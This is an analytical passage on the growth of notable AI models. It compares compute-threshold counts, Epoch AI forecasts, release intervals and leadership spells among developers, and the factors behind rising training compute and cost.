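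Of the 70 base models, 44 have an estimate of training compute, and a count by compute can include only those. The count for 2023 can therefore be 119, 105, 70 or 44, depending on the date of the data, whether post-trained models are included, and whether a compute estimate is required.

From 2010, the number of notable base models grew by 12% a year, which doubles it in about six years, and the number with compute estimates grew by 18% a year, which doubles it in about four. Both rates cannot continue indefinitely, because the models with estimates are a subset of all notable base models and would outnumber them from about 2032.

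It isn't clear whether the yearly number of models is growing exponentially, by a constant percentage, or linearly, by a constant amount. Epoch AI fitted both kinds of curve to the yearly counts of models with compute estimates and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and complexity, so a lower score is better. For 2010 to 2024, the straight line fits slightly better, with a score of 59 against 71 for the exponential, and adds three or four models to the yearly number each year. When Epoch AI started in 2000 instead, the exponential fitted better, with a score of 112 against 124.

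Epoch AI preferred the exponential for its main forecast, partly because of the longer series and partly because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially. The exponential gives 162 notable models a year by 2030, while the straight line gives 68. The data up to 2024 support a rise in the number of notable models, but not an accelerating one.

The straight line does well partly because the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes the fall mostly to gaps in the data, though it thinks some of it could be real. In a copy of its database from a year earlier, the fall began in an earlier year, as one would expect if each year's models are added gradually. Developers have also disclosed less, which probably explains part of the difference between this count and the AI Index's. The AI Index does not require a compute estimate, and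 its yearly count rose from 78 in 2021 to 119 in 2023.

### Models above a fixed amount of compute

Counting models above a compute threshold avoids judgements about which models are notable. Lawmakers use thresholds for the same reason. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The usual lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP, which defines a large-scale model. At late-2023 prices, a training run of that size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

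Rahman and colleagues found that the number of new models above 10^23 FLOP rose from two in 2020 to 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Those figures leave out 86 models that, as of April 2024, might have passed the threshold but whose developers had not published enough to confirm it.

A narrower series, limited to notable models with compute estimates, runs 2, 9, 29 and 54 for 2020 to 2023. These are almost certainly running totals, which would mean 2 new models in 2020, 7 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. A count of 54 for 2023 alone would exceed the 44 notable base models with compute estimates that Epoch AI found for that year at every level of compute. Epoch AI's later total of 84 such models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025 also fits this reading. The total of 2 for 2020 must leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which had passed that threshold in 2017.

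The narrower series nearly matches the count by Rahman and colleagues in 2022 (20 against 21) but is well below it in 2023 (25 against 42). A model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2020 was one of the largest in the world. By the end of 2023, the largest had used 500 times as much, and a model at the threshold was much less likely to break a record or attract attention. As a result, counts of notable models leave out a growing share of the models above a low threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable.

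Charts that divide large-scale models by type can instead lead to overcounting. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* divides them into language, vision, games and other fields, and counts a model that belongs to two fields in both. Adding the fields together therefore gives a total that is too high, and the excess grows as more models handle images as well as text.

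The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP began to rise later. GPT-4 was the first to pass this level, in March 2023. The most detailed list, from Epoch AI in mid-2025, has 33 models. Epoch AI searched the recent releases of companies with enough chips for such a training run, and looked for unfamiliar models that scored as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Four of the listed models came out in 2023, about 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, so there were about 21 by the end of 2024.

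The exact number is much less certain than the rise. Epoch AI rates the compute estimates for only nine of the 33 models as high-precision, and eight have no numerical estimate. For example, Epoch AI included OpenAI's video generator Sora because people preferred its output to that of a Meta model that had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more chips. Six more models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could move them below the threshold. One of these is Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection AI. The company said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had used 10^25 FLOP.

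Epoch AI thinks another 22 models fell below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out that they reached it. Including them would raise the total from 33 to 55. A strict count of training runs would probably drop o1 and o3, which OpenAI seems to have built on a model like GPT-4o. None of these corrections would reverse the increase from 2023 to 2024, since that would require removing most of the 2024 models while keeping the four from 2023.

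### Models close to the largest

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. The usual rule counts a model if its training compute is at least a tenth of the largest so far. By this rule, 7 notable models qualified in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The count fell after 2021, while the number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP kept rising.

| Year | Notable models (Stanford HAI, 2026 edition) | New models above 10^23 FLOP (Rahman and colleagues) | New notable models above 10^23 FLOP | New models above 10^25 FLOP (from Epoch AI's list) | Notable models within a factor of ten of the largest |
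|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2021 | 78 | — | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| 2022 | 91 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 2023 | 119 | 42 | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 98 | — | — | 17 | — |

Epoch AI found that the number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest had grown by 11% a year since 2010, a trend it calls weak. The median year had only three such models. The fitted trend implies about six for 2024, fewer than in any of the four years in the table, partly because Epoch AI counts only base models. With numbers this small, adding or removing two or three models can noticeably change the growth rate, so an increase is possible but the data do not establish one.

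The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run depends heavily on when that run took place. After PaLM came out in April 2022, a new model needed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to count. After GPT-4 it needed 2 × 10^24, and after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in December 2023, 5 × 10^24. Each increase excluded models that would have counted a month earlier. When no larger run appears for a while, other developers catch up and the number rises.

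The bar seems to have stayed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, since no model released that year has a compute estimate above Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. Epoch AI's list includes 14 models from 2024 with numerical estimates above 10^25 FLOP, more than double the bar. Some smaller models also exceed it, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At least 15 models therefore passed the bar in 2024, against 11 in 2023, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the list isn't limited to notable models.

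In February 2025, Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, raised the threshold for being counted roughly ninefold, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have been among the largest models in the world in 2024, but it was now too small to count, which could happen without any change in Anthropic's pace of work.

### Why the two kinds of threshold disagree

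In most years since 2010, a few models used nearly as much compute as the largest and many used far less. Epoch AI compared each year's models with the largest training run and found no clear trend in the shape of this distribution, although single years differed a lot. Suppose that the shape stays exactly the same. Let N be the number of new models in a year, M the compute of the largest, and S(r) the share of models that use at least r times as much compute as the largest. Then

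number above a fixed threshold c = N × S(c/M)

number within a factor of ten of the largest = N × S(0.1).

In the second formula, only N can change, so the number of models near the largest grows exactly as fast as the total number of models. In the first formula, growth in M also matters, because it lowers c/M and moves the threshold into a part of the distribution with more models. The 10^25 threshold was about half the size of the largest run when GPT-4 came out, a fifth after Gemini 1.0 Ultra and a fiftieth after Grok-3. More models would therefore pass the threshold each year even if developers released the same number every year.

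The table shows the effect using five models from 2023. The last column lists their hypothetical compute if every developer had used five times as much.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Five times as much (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
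| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| **Models with at least 10^25 FLOP** | **3** | **4** |
| **Models within a factor of ten of the largest** | **3** | **3** |

Falcon-180B passes 10^25 FLOP in the last column, but it still has less than a tenth of Gemini's compute. Another fivefold increase would take Llama 2 past 10^25 as well. All five models would then be above the fixed threshold, but the number near the largest would still be three. The count above a fixed threshold can therefore rise solely because training runs get larger, even if the number of releases stays the same.

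The largest model's share of total compute also limits how many others can be close to it in compute. The notable models of 2023 with known compute used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, of which Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25, or 37%. Gemini and the models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of the total, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That leaves about 7 × 10^25 for the others in the group. Each of them must have used at least 5 × 10^24, a tenth of Gemini's compute, so there can have been at most 14. The recorded number for 2023 is 10, or 11 with Gemini.

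If every training run in 2023 had been five times larger, the total, the largest run and the minimum for the group would all have grown fivefold, and the limit would still be 14. There is room for more models near the largest only if total compute grows faster than the largest run. This can happen if other developers increase their spending faster than the leader does, or if the leader divides its compute among several big models. Total compute was 2.7 times the largest run in 2023. In Epoch AI's main forecast for the years to 2030, it is about five times the largest run, which would leave room for considerably more models.

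The real distribution does not keep exactly the same shape. The number of notable models with compute estimates grew by 18% a year, while the number near the largest grew by 11%, so models near the largest have become a smaller share of the total. But the simple model explains the main pattern in the table. Between 2020 and 2023, the largest run grew more than a hundredfold, from about 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the yearly number of notable models only a little more than doubled. Most of the rise in models above 10^23 FLOP must therefore have come from larger training runs.

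A regulator needs the fixed threshold to know how many models its rules will cover. The relative threshold deserves more weight in judging whether leading models came out more often, because by 2024 a model trained with 10^23 FLOP was far behind the leading ones.

### Forecasts and what happened next

Epoch AI used the same reasoning to forecast the counts. It first projected the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected the number of notable base models and drew each one's compute at random from the historical distribution, adjusted for the expected number of models near the largest. Finally, it counted the models above each threshold. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of the one from 2017 can change the predicted number by up to a factor of two.

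Epoch AI tested the method by withholding recent data. With data up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. Those errors are modest for counts in the dozens but large for the highest thresholds, where there may be only a few models.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's main forecast was about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Grok-3 was the first such model. The forecasts for the start of 2027 were about 10 in a low scenario and about 80 in a high one. In the low scenario, investment levels off after the data centres already under construction are finished, and only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level.

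The early results were below the main forecast. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Some of the eight models without a numerical estimate could also be above that level, but at least three of them (o1, Sora and Veo 2) came out before Grok-3, which Epoch AI considered the first model to reach it. GPT-4.5 is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could also have passed 10^26, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

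The forecast assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but published estimates show slower growth. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

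The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is uncertain because the estimates would miss any undisclosed training run. Still, several prominent models that the forecast might have placed above that threshold seem to have stayed below it, so the lower scenario of 10 models by the start of 2027 looks more accurate than the main forecast of 30. In an earlier projection, from April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 did so in February 2025, only slightly later than projected.

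The forecast for the total number of models is harder to check because it covers only base models, while Stanford HAI's count includes post-trained ones. Extending the 12% trend gave 88 notable base models for 2025, and Stanford HAI counted 95 models of both kinds. If two-thirds of those were base models, as with the 105 models recorded for 2023 in the earlier copy, there would be about 63. That is well below 88, but the count for 2024 rose by 37 in the eleven months after it was first published, and a similar rise for 2025 would close most of the gap.

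## How the time between leading releases has changed

Yearly counts combine many developers, so they can rise even when no developer releases models any faster. The time between one developer's releases measures its pace directly. The time between the largest upgrades, such as the roughly three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, grew until 2023. Smaller upgrades then became common, and in 2024 OpenAI released a new flagship every three or four months.

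### Generations and the versions between them

OpenAI's numbered models are the longest series from a single developer.

| Model | Date | Months since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | — |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

The first gap appears in The Asia Business Daily's *New AI Models in Just Two Months...AI Race Accelerates*. The dates of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI's table of model versions. The date of GPT-6 Astra comes from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the wait for GPT-4 as 29 months, but that is the next gap, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

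The early gaps between GPT models depend on which event counts as the release. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published the largest version nine months later. By the later date, GPT-2 came 17 months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 came about seven months after GPT-2. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is the longest whichever date is used.

OpenAI also chooses its models' version numbers. Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is about six times Epoch's mid-2025 estimate for the same model and nearly six times its figure for GPT-5. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, the wait after GPT-4 would have been just under two years.

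The gaps between Anthropic's generations also grew at first. Claude 2 came four months after Claude 1, Claude 3 eight months later, and Claude 4 fifteen months after that. Claude Fable 5 came thirteen months after Claude 4, in June 2026. Google's first three Gemini generations, released from December 2023 to November 2025, came about a year apart.

In between, all three companies released new versions of their flagships. The next table covers March 2023 to December 2024. It leaves out smaller models and most updates that kept an old name, but it includes Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored four points higher on the ECI than the original. OpenAI's two updates of GPT-4o that summer and autumn differed by only 0.1 points.

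| Developer | Flagship versions | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 | 237, 189, 122, 96 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 119, 133, 104, 108, 124 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71, 300 |

Only OpenAI clearly sped up in these two years. Its gaps between releases shrank less smoothly if the April 2024 update of GPT-4 Turbo is counted, which splits the 189-day gap into gaps of 155 and 34 days. Anthropic released a flagship model about every four months throughout. Google's two gaps are too few to show a trend.

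Anthropic's acceleration came in 2025, and OpenAI's continued. Segreto's average gap between OpenAI releases is 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026. For Anthropic, it is 116, 55 and 29. Such averages can fall because a company starts selling more kinds of model, so it helps to follow one product. The average gap between Anthropic's Opus models also fell clearly, but by less, from 86 days between May 2025 and February 2026 to 57 days from then until September.

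The trend at other companies is less clear. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major releases from five developers since early 2023 and found a steadily rising rate only at Anthropic and OpenAI. In that count, Google's rate held steady and then rose in the spring of 2026, whereas Segreto found that the gap between Google's releases widened that year. Both analyses count no frontier release from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, with a score within a point of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

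The Japanese newspaper Nikkei surveyed nine leading companies, five American and four Chinese. Since April 2026 they had updated their high-performance models every 44 days on average, a third of the earlier interval, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). This suggests that the acceleration has spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, although the average could include some companies that did not speed up.

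All these figures depend on which models count as flagships. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, Segreto gives an average gap of 29 days between releases, and 新智元 gives 46. Counting only Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 gives 45 days, so Segreto probably included mid-sized models.

### How long each model stayed in the lead

A new flagship may still be worse than a model that a rival already sells. Epoch AI therefore also measured how long each model held the highest ECI score before another overtook it. These are the six longest leads from March 2023 to June 2026:

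| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Epoch AI dates the end of GPT-4's lead to February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

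The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations: GPT-4 was so far ahead that rivals needed a year to match it, and competition has become much fiercer since. The series begins with GPT-4, so it cannot show whether year-long leads were normal before, but Epoch AI thinks they probably were not, based on rough scores for earlier models.

Even excluding GPT-4's lead, leads became shorter, though not steadily. At least two models held the lead in the 112 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next three leads averaged 93 days, and the nine after that averaged 44. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) used a different index, on which the intervals were also irregular. The average gap over the latest five record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

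Some leads ended because of score differences too small to mean much. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher, even though each score is uncertain by several points. Without GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it, and would have replaced o1 as the model with the second-longest lead. A small difference also kept Claude Fable 5 out of first place in June 2026, when it fell short by 0.3 points.

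The Decoder says the lead changed hands 17 times, but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. Only four of the ten changes after o1 were to a different developer. Counted by developer, OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, for 216 days from April 2025, and again from December 2025 until at least June 2026. These periods are shorter than GPT-4's year but far longer than seven weeks. A company that splits one improvement across three releases can take the lead three times, so short leads partly reflect how companies divide up their progress. When Epoch AI tests whether capabilities have accelerated, it corrects for a similar effect by drawing a line between record-setting models instead of treating each as a sudden jump.

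Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, also found that one or two developers at a time had led its index for most of the period since late 2022. The field was closer by July 2026, when six developers had a model scoring above 50 and the top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Epoch AI's count of leads ends in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first on the index with a score of 161. Globaïa's chart of the same index shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place by November.

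### Gaps pooled across developers

Many popular charts from 2026 pool several companies' releases and show the time from each release to the next. This time can fall even if no company speeds up. If five companies each release a model every 120 days, a new model appears every 24 days on average (120/5). If five more companies join at the same pace, the average falls to 12 days.

When developers have different paces, their release rates add up. If developer i releases a model every g_i days on average, the pooled gap G is given by

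1/G = 1/g_1 + 1/g_2 + … + 1/g_n.

Adding a developer adds releases to the pool, so it shortens the pooled gap even if the new developer is the slowest. 新智元 counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more, which reduced the gap to about six days, the basis for the article's headline. Individually, though, the Chinese developers averaged 95 days between flagships, compared with 33 for Anthropic and 44 for OpenAI.

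Multiplying a pooled gap by the number of developers gives a rough average gap per developer. The table does this for a chart that spread widely on X in September 2026, which 新智元 reproduced, and for figures from *Still So Early* (Segreto, Keenable and Berjikly). All gaps are in days.

| Source | Developers | Pooled gap, 2023 | Pooled gap, 2026 | Gap per developer, 2023 | Gap per developer, 2026 |
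|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in 新智元 | 2 | 73 | 18 | 146 | 36 |
| Berjikly | 3 | 51 | 15 | 153 | 45 |
| Segreto | 7 | 38 | 8 | 266 | 56 |
| Keenable | 10 | 17 | 4 | 174 | 39 |

The pooled gaps for 2026 range from 4 to 18 days, but the gaps per developer range only from 36 to 56 days, so most of the disagreement between the sources comes from how many companies they include. The fall since 2023 is largely real, since the gap fell to a quarter of its length even for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which both released models throughout. The two wider pools probably exaggerate the fall. Some of their companies had not yet released a model in early 2023, so multiplying the pooled gap by all seven or ten companies makes the 2023 gap per developer too long.

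Segreto calls the pooled trend "largely a composition effect" of more companies joining, but his own numbers only partly support this. He counts 12 flagship releases in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Judging by their average gaps between releases, OpenAI and Anthropic made about 7 of the 12 and 14 of the 24, so more than half of the increase came from two companies that were already releasing flagship models. The Asia Business Daily similarly counts six models from the two companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025.

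Releases accelerated less before 2025. Segreto counts 8 releases in 2023 and 12 in 2024, but his 2023 count starts on 14 March, and at the same rate a full year would have had 10. Keenable's count rises much faster, from 21 to 55. It includes developers that Segreto leaves out, such as the French company Mistral, and seems to include more smaller models. Most of the growth in 2024 therefore probably came from smaller models and other companies rather than from the flagships of the best-known developers.

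Some people who publicise these figures have an interest in them. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the two-company chart with a prediction of one new model a day by early 2027. That pace would require 36 developers as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. Keenable's report, which its software produced automatically at a user's request, ends with an invitation to use the software, and the company does not vouch for the contents. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that all the companies were releasing models faster. He spoke in a week when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each released a model, and gave the end of the summer holidays as part of the reason. In the same article, Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, says that developers keep reminding customers that they are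 innovating at least as fast as their rivals.

Under a broad enough definition of a release, the rate is close to one a day. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 frontier and major open-weight models from January 2025 to October 2026. That is about one every two days, even without counting image, video and speech models.

By contrast, Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found no upward trend in Artificial Analysis's catalogue, with major developers releasing about 20 models a month since November 2025. Tunguz, an investor, argues that cheaper models are good enough for most uses, as more of the start-ups he backs have decided. His finding is compatible with faster releases from OpenAI and Anthropic if other companies slowed down or if flagships replaced smaller models in the total.

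Nine months is also too short to tell a flat rate from a slow rise. Eleven providers in LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* together released about 25 models a month in the 90 days to November 2026, compared with 17 a month over the tracker's whole record. The rate may therefore have risen after Tunguz wrote, but the tracker counts minor models along with flagships, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

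### Three factors behind the number of releases

The total for any group of companies is the product of three numbers:

releases per year = developers × base models per developer per year × releases per base model.

This is true by definition, but it separates three ways the total can grow. More companies can enter, each company can do more large training runs, or companies can turn each base model into more products through post-training.

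The releases of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek illustrate roughly how much each factor contributed. In 2020, only OpenAI, with GPT-3, and Google, with the chatbot Meena, published a language model that had used more than 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist yet. For 2024, the table lists the main full-size models. It also includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a smaller line, because it was Google's strongest new model that December.

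| Developer | New base models, 2024 | Further releases, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo update, two GPT-4o updates, o1-preview, o1 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro update, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.2 90B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Grok-2 update |
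| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V2.5 |

That makes 10 base models and 12 further releases, 22 in all.

| | 2020 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 6 | 3.0 times |
| Base models per developer | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| Releases per base model | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 times |
| **Releases** | **2** | **22** | **11 times** |

New developers contributed most to the increase, followed by more releases per base model. This order depends on which companies are counted. Adding Mistral and Alibaba would raise the number of developers further. For OpenAI alone, the whole increase from one release to six came from more releases per base model.

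The second and third factors are also harder to separate than they appear in the table, because companies seldom disclose which models share a base. For example, if OpenAI pretrained a new model for o1 instead of building on one like GPT-4o, it had two new base models in 2024 and only three releases for each.

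## How training runs grew and what that did to release timing

Every base model needs its own large training run, so how many a developer can produce depends partly on how long the runs take. Between 2012 and 2024, computers became fast enough that repeating a record-breaking run from a few years earlier took only days. But developers also made their largest runs so much bigger that the time they took grew from less than a week for AlexNet to months.

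### Estimates of how fast compute grew

In May 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero had used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. In the half-century before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, roughly the pace at which chips improved. OpenAI saw no clear reason for the faster trend to stop soon.

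OpenAI's trend in training compute stopped holding soon after 2018. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

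*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's analysis. It found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to early 2022, slower than OpenAI had estimated. Most of the difference comes from adding the years after 2017 rather than from the larger sample, because the same data limited to OpenAI's period gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

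Either a single trend slowed down, or companies began training a separate class of models with unusually large amounts of compute in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation. In their view, OpenAI mixed ordinary and high-compute models, and the jump between them looked like rapid growth. Within the high-compute class, compute doubled only every 9.9 months. That figure rests on 16 models, which the team first picked out by eye, and they say they are not confident in the distinction between the classes.

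AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero strongly affect any estimate of compute growth because they used far more compute than other models of 2017, mostly to simulate games. They make the trend steeper over OpenAI's period because they come at its end, and flatter over later periods because they come near the start. Compute grew 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but only about 140-fold in the next five and a half, to GPT-4.

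With three times as many compute estimates and data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year for notable models and 5.3-fold for models in the top ten at their release. Growth in the top ten slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year if the two AlphaGo models are excluded or 3.3-fold if they are included. Epoch AI summarizes the overall growth as four to five times a year. It suggests, without much confidence, that early researchers could scale up quickly because they used far less compute than was available, but that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

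| Estimate | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prominent compute-heavy results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2012–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, expensive models only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI, top ten | 2010–2024 | 5.0 | 5.3 times |
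| Epoch AI, top ten without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 5.8 | 4.2 times |

Comparing AlexNet with GPT-4 gives a similar result. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in September 2012, and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023. That is a 42-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings in 126 months, so training compute doubled about every five months and grew 5.3-fold a year. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, but even if it were wrong by a factor of three, the yearly growth over this period would still be between 4.8-fold and 5.9-fold. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, the largest run would have reached 7 × 10^28 FLOP by the time GPT-4 came out, more than 3,000 times what GPT-4 used.

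Epoch AI also checked its summary by projecting forward from GPT-3 to March 2023. Growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and five times gives 3 × 10^25, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. This is a weak test because the data that produced the growth rates already included GPT-4. Data only up to June 2020 would have given rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, and therefore predictions from about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

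### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The next table splits the growth in training compute from AlexNet to GPT-4 into the factors used to estimate compute from hardware. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run reaches. GPT-4's hardware and training duration come from secondhand reports, and its utilisation is the value that makes those figures match the compute estimate.

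| | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500 times |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 197 times |
| Days | 5.5 | 95 | 17 times |
| Utilisation | 33% | 33% | none |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **5 × 10^17** | **2.1 × 10^25** | **42 million times** |

More chips account for over half of the growth, measured in doublings. Using many chips at once was hard at first. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics cards. Large projects used 10 to 100 over the next two years, but dividing the training examples among still more cards brought diminishing returns. From 2016, researchers found ways to process many more examples at once, and faster connections between chips also helped. Part of the gain in speed per chip comes from less precise arithmetic, since the speed given for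 GPT-4's chips, Nvidia's A100s, is for 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor in training compute has grown across many frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year (about 40% of the growth in compute), training time 1.53-fold (33%) and chip speed 1.41-fold (27%). These rates multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute over the same years, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Utilisation may have improved by about 10% a year, but data were available for only 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out.

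Spending rose more slowly than compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Their estimate amortises hardware, counting only the share of its useful life that a training run uses. AI chips and staff were the largest costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Energy made up 2–6% of the total.

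Hardware gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Combined with 2.4-fold growth in spending, that would raise compute 3.2-fold a year, somewhat less than the observed four- to fivefold growth. The gap is not very surprising, because the estimates cover different models and years. On either set of figures, most of the growth came from higher spending.

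Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If costs had kept growing 2.4 times a year, the largest run would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run that September, so costs may not pass $1 billion by 2027.

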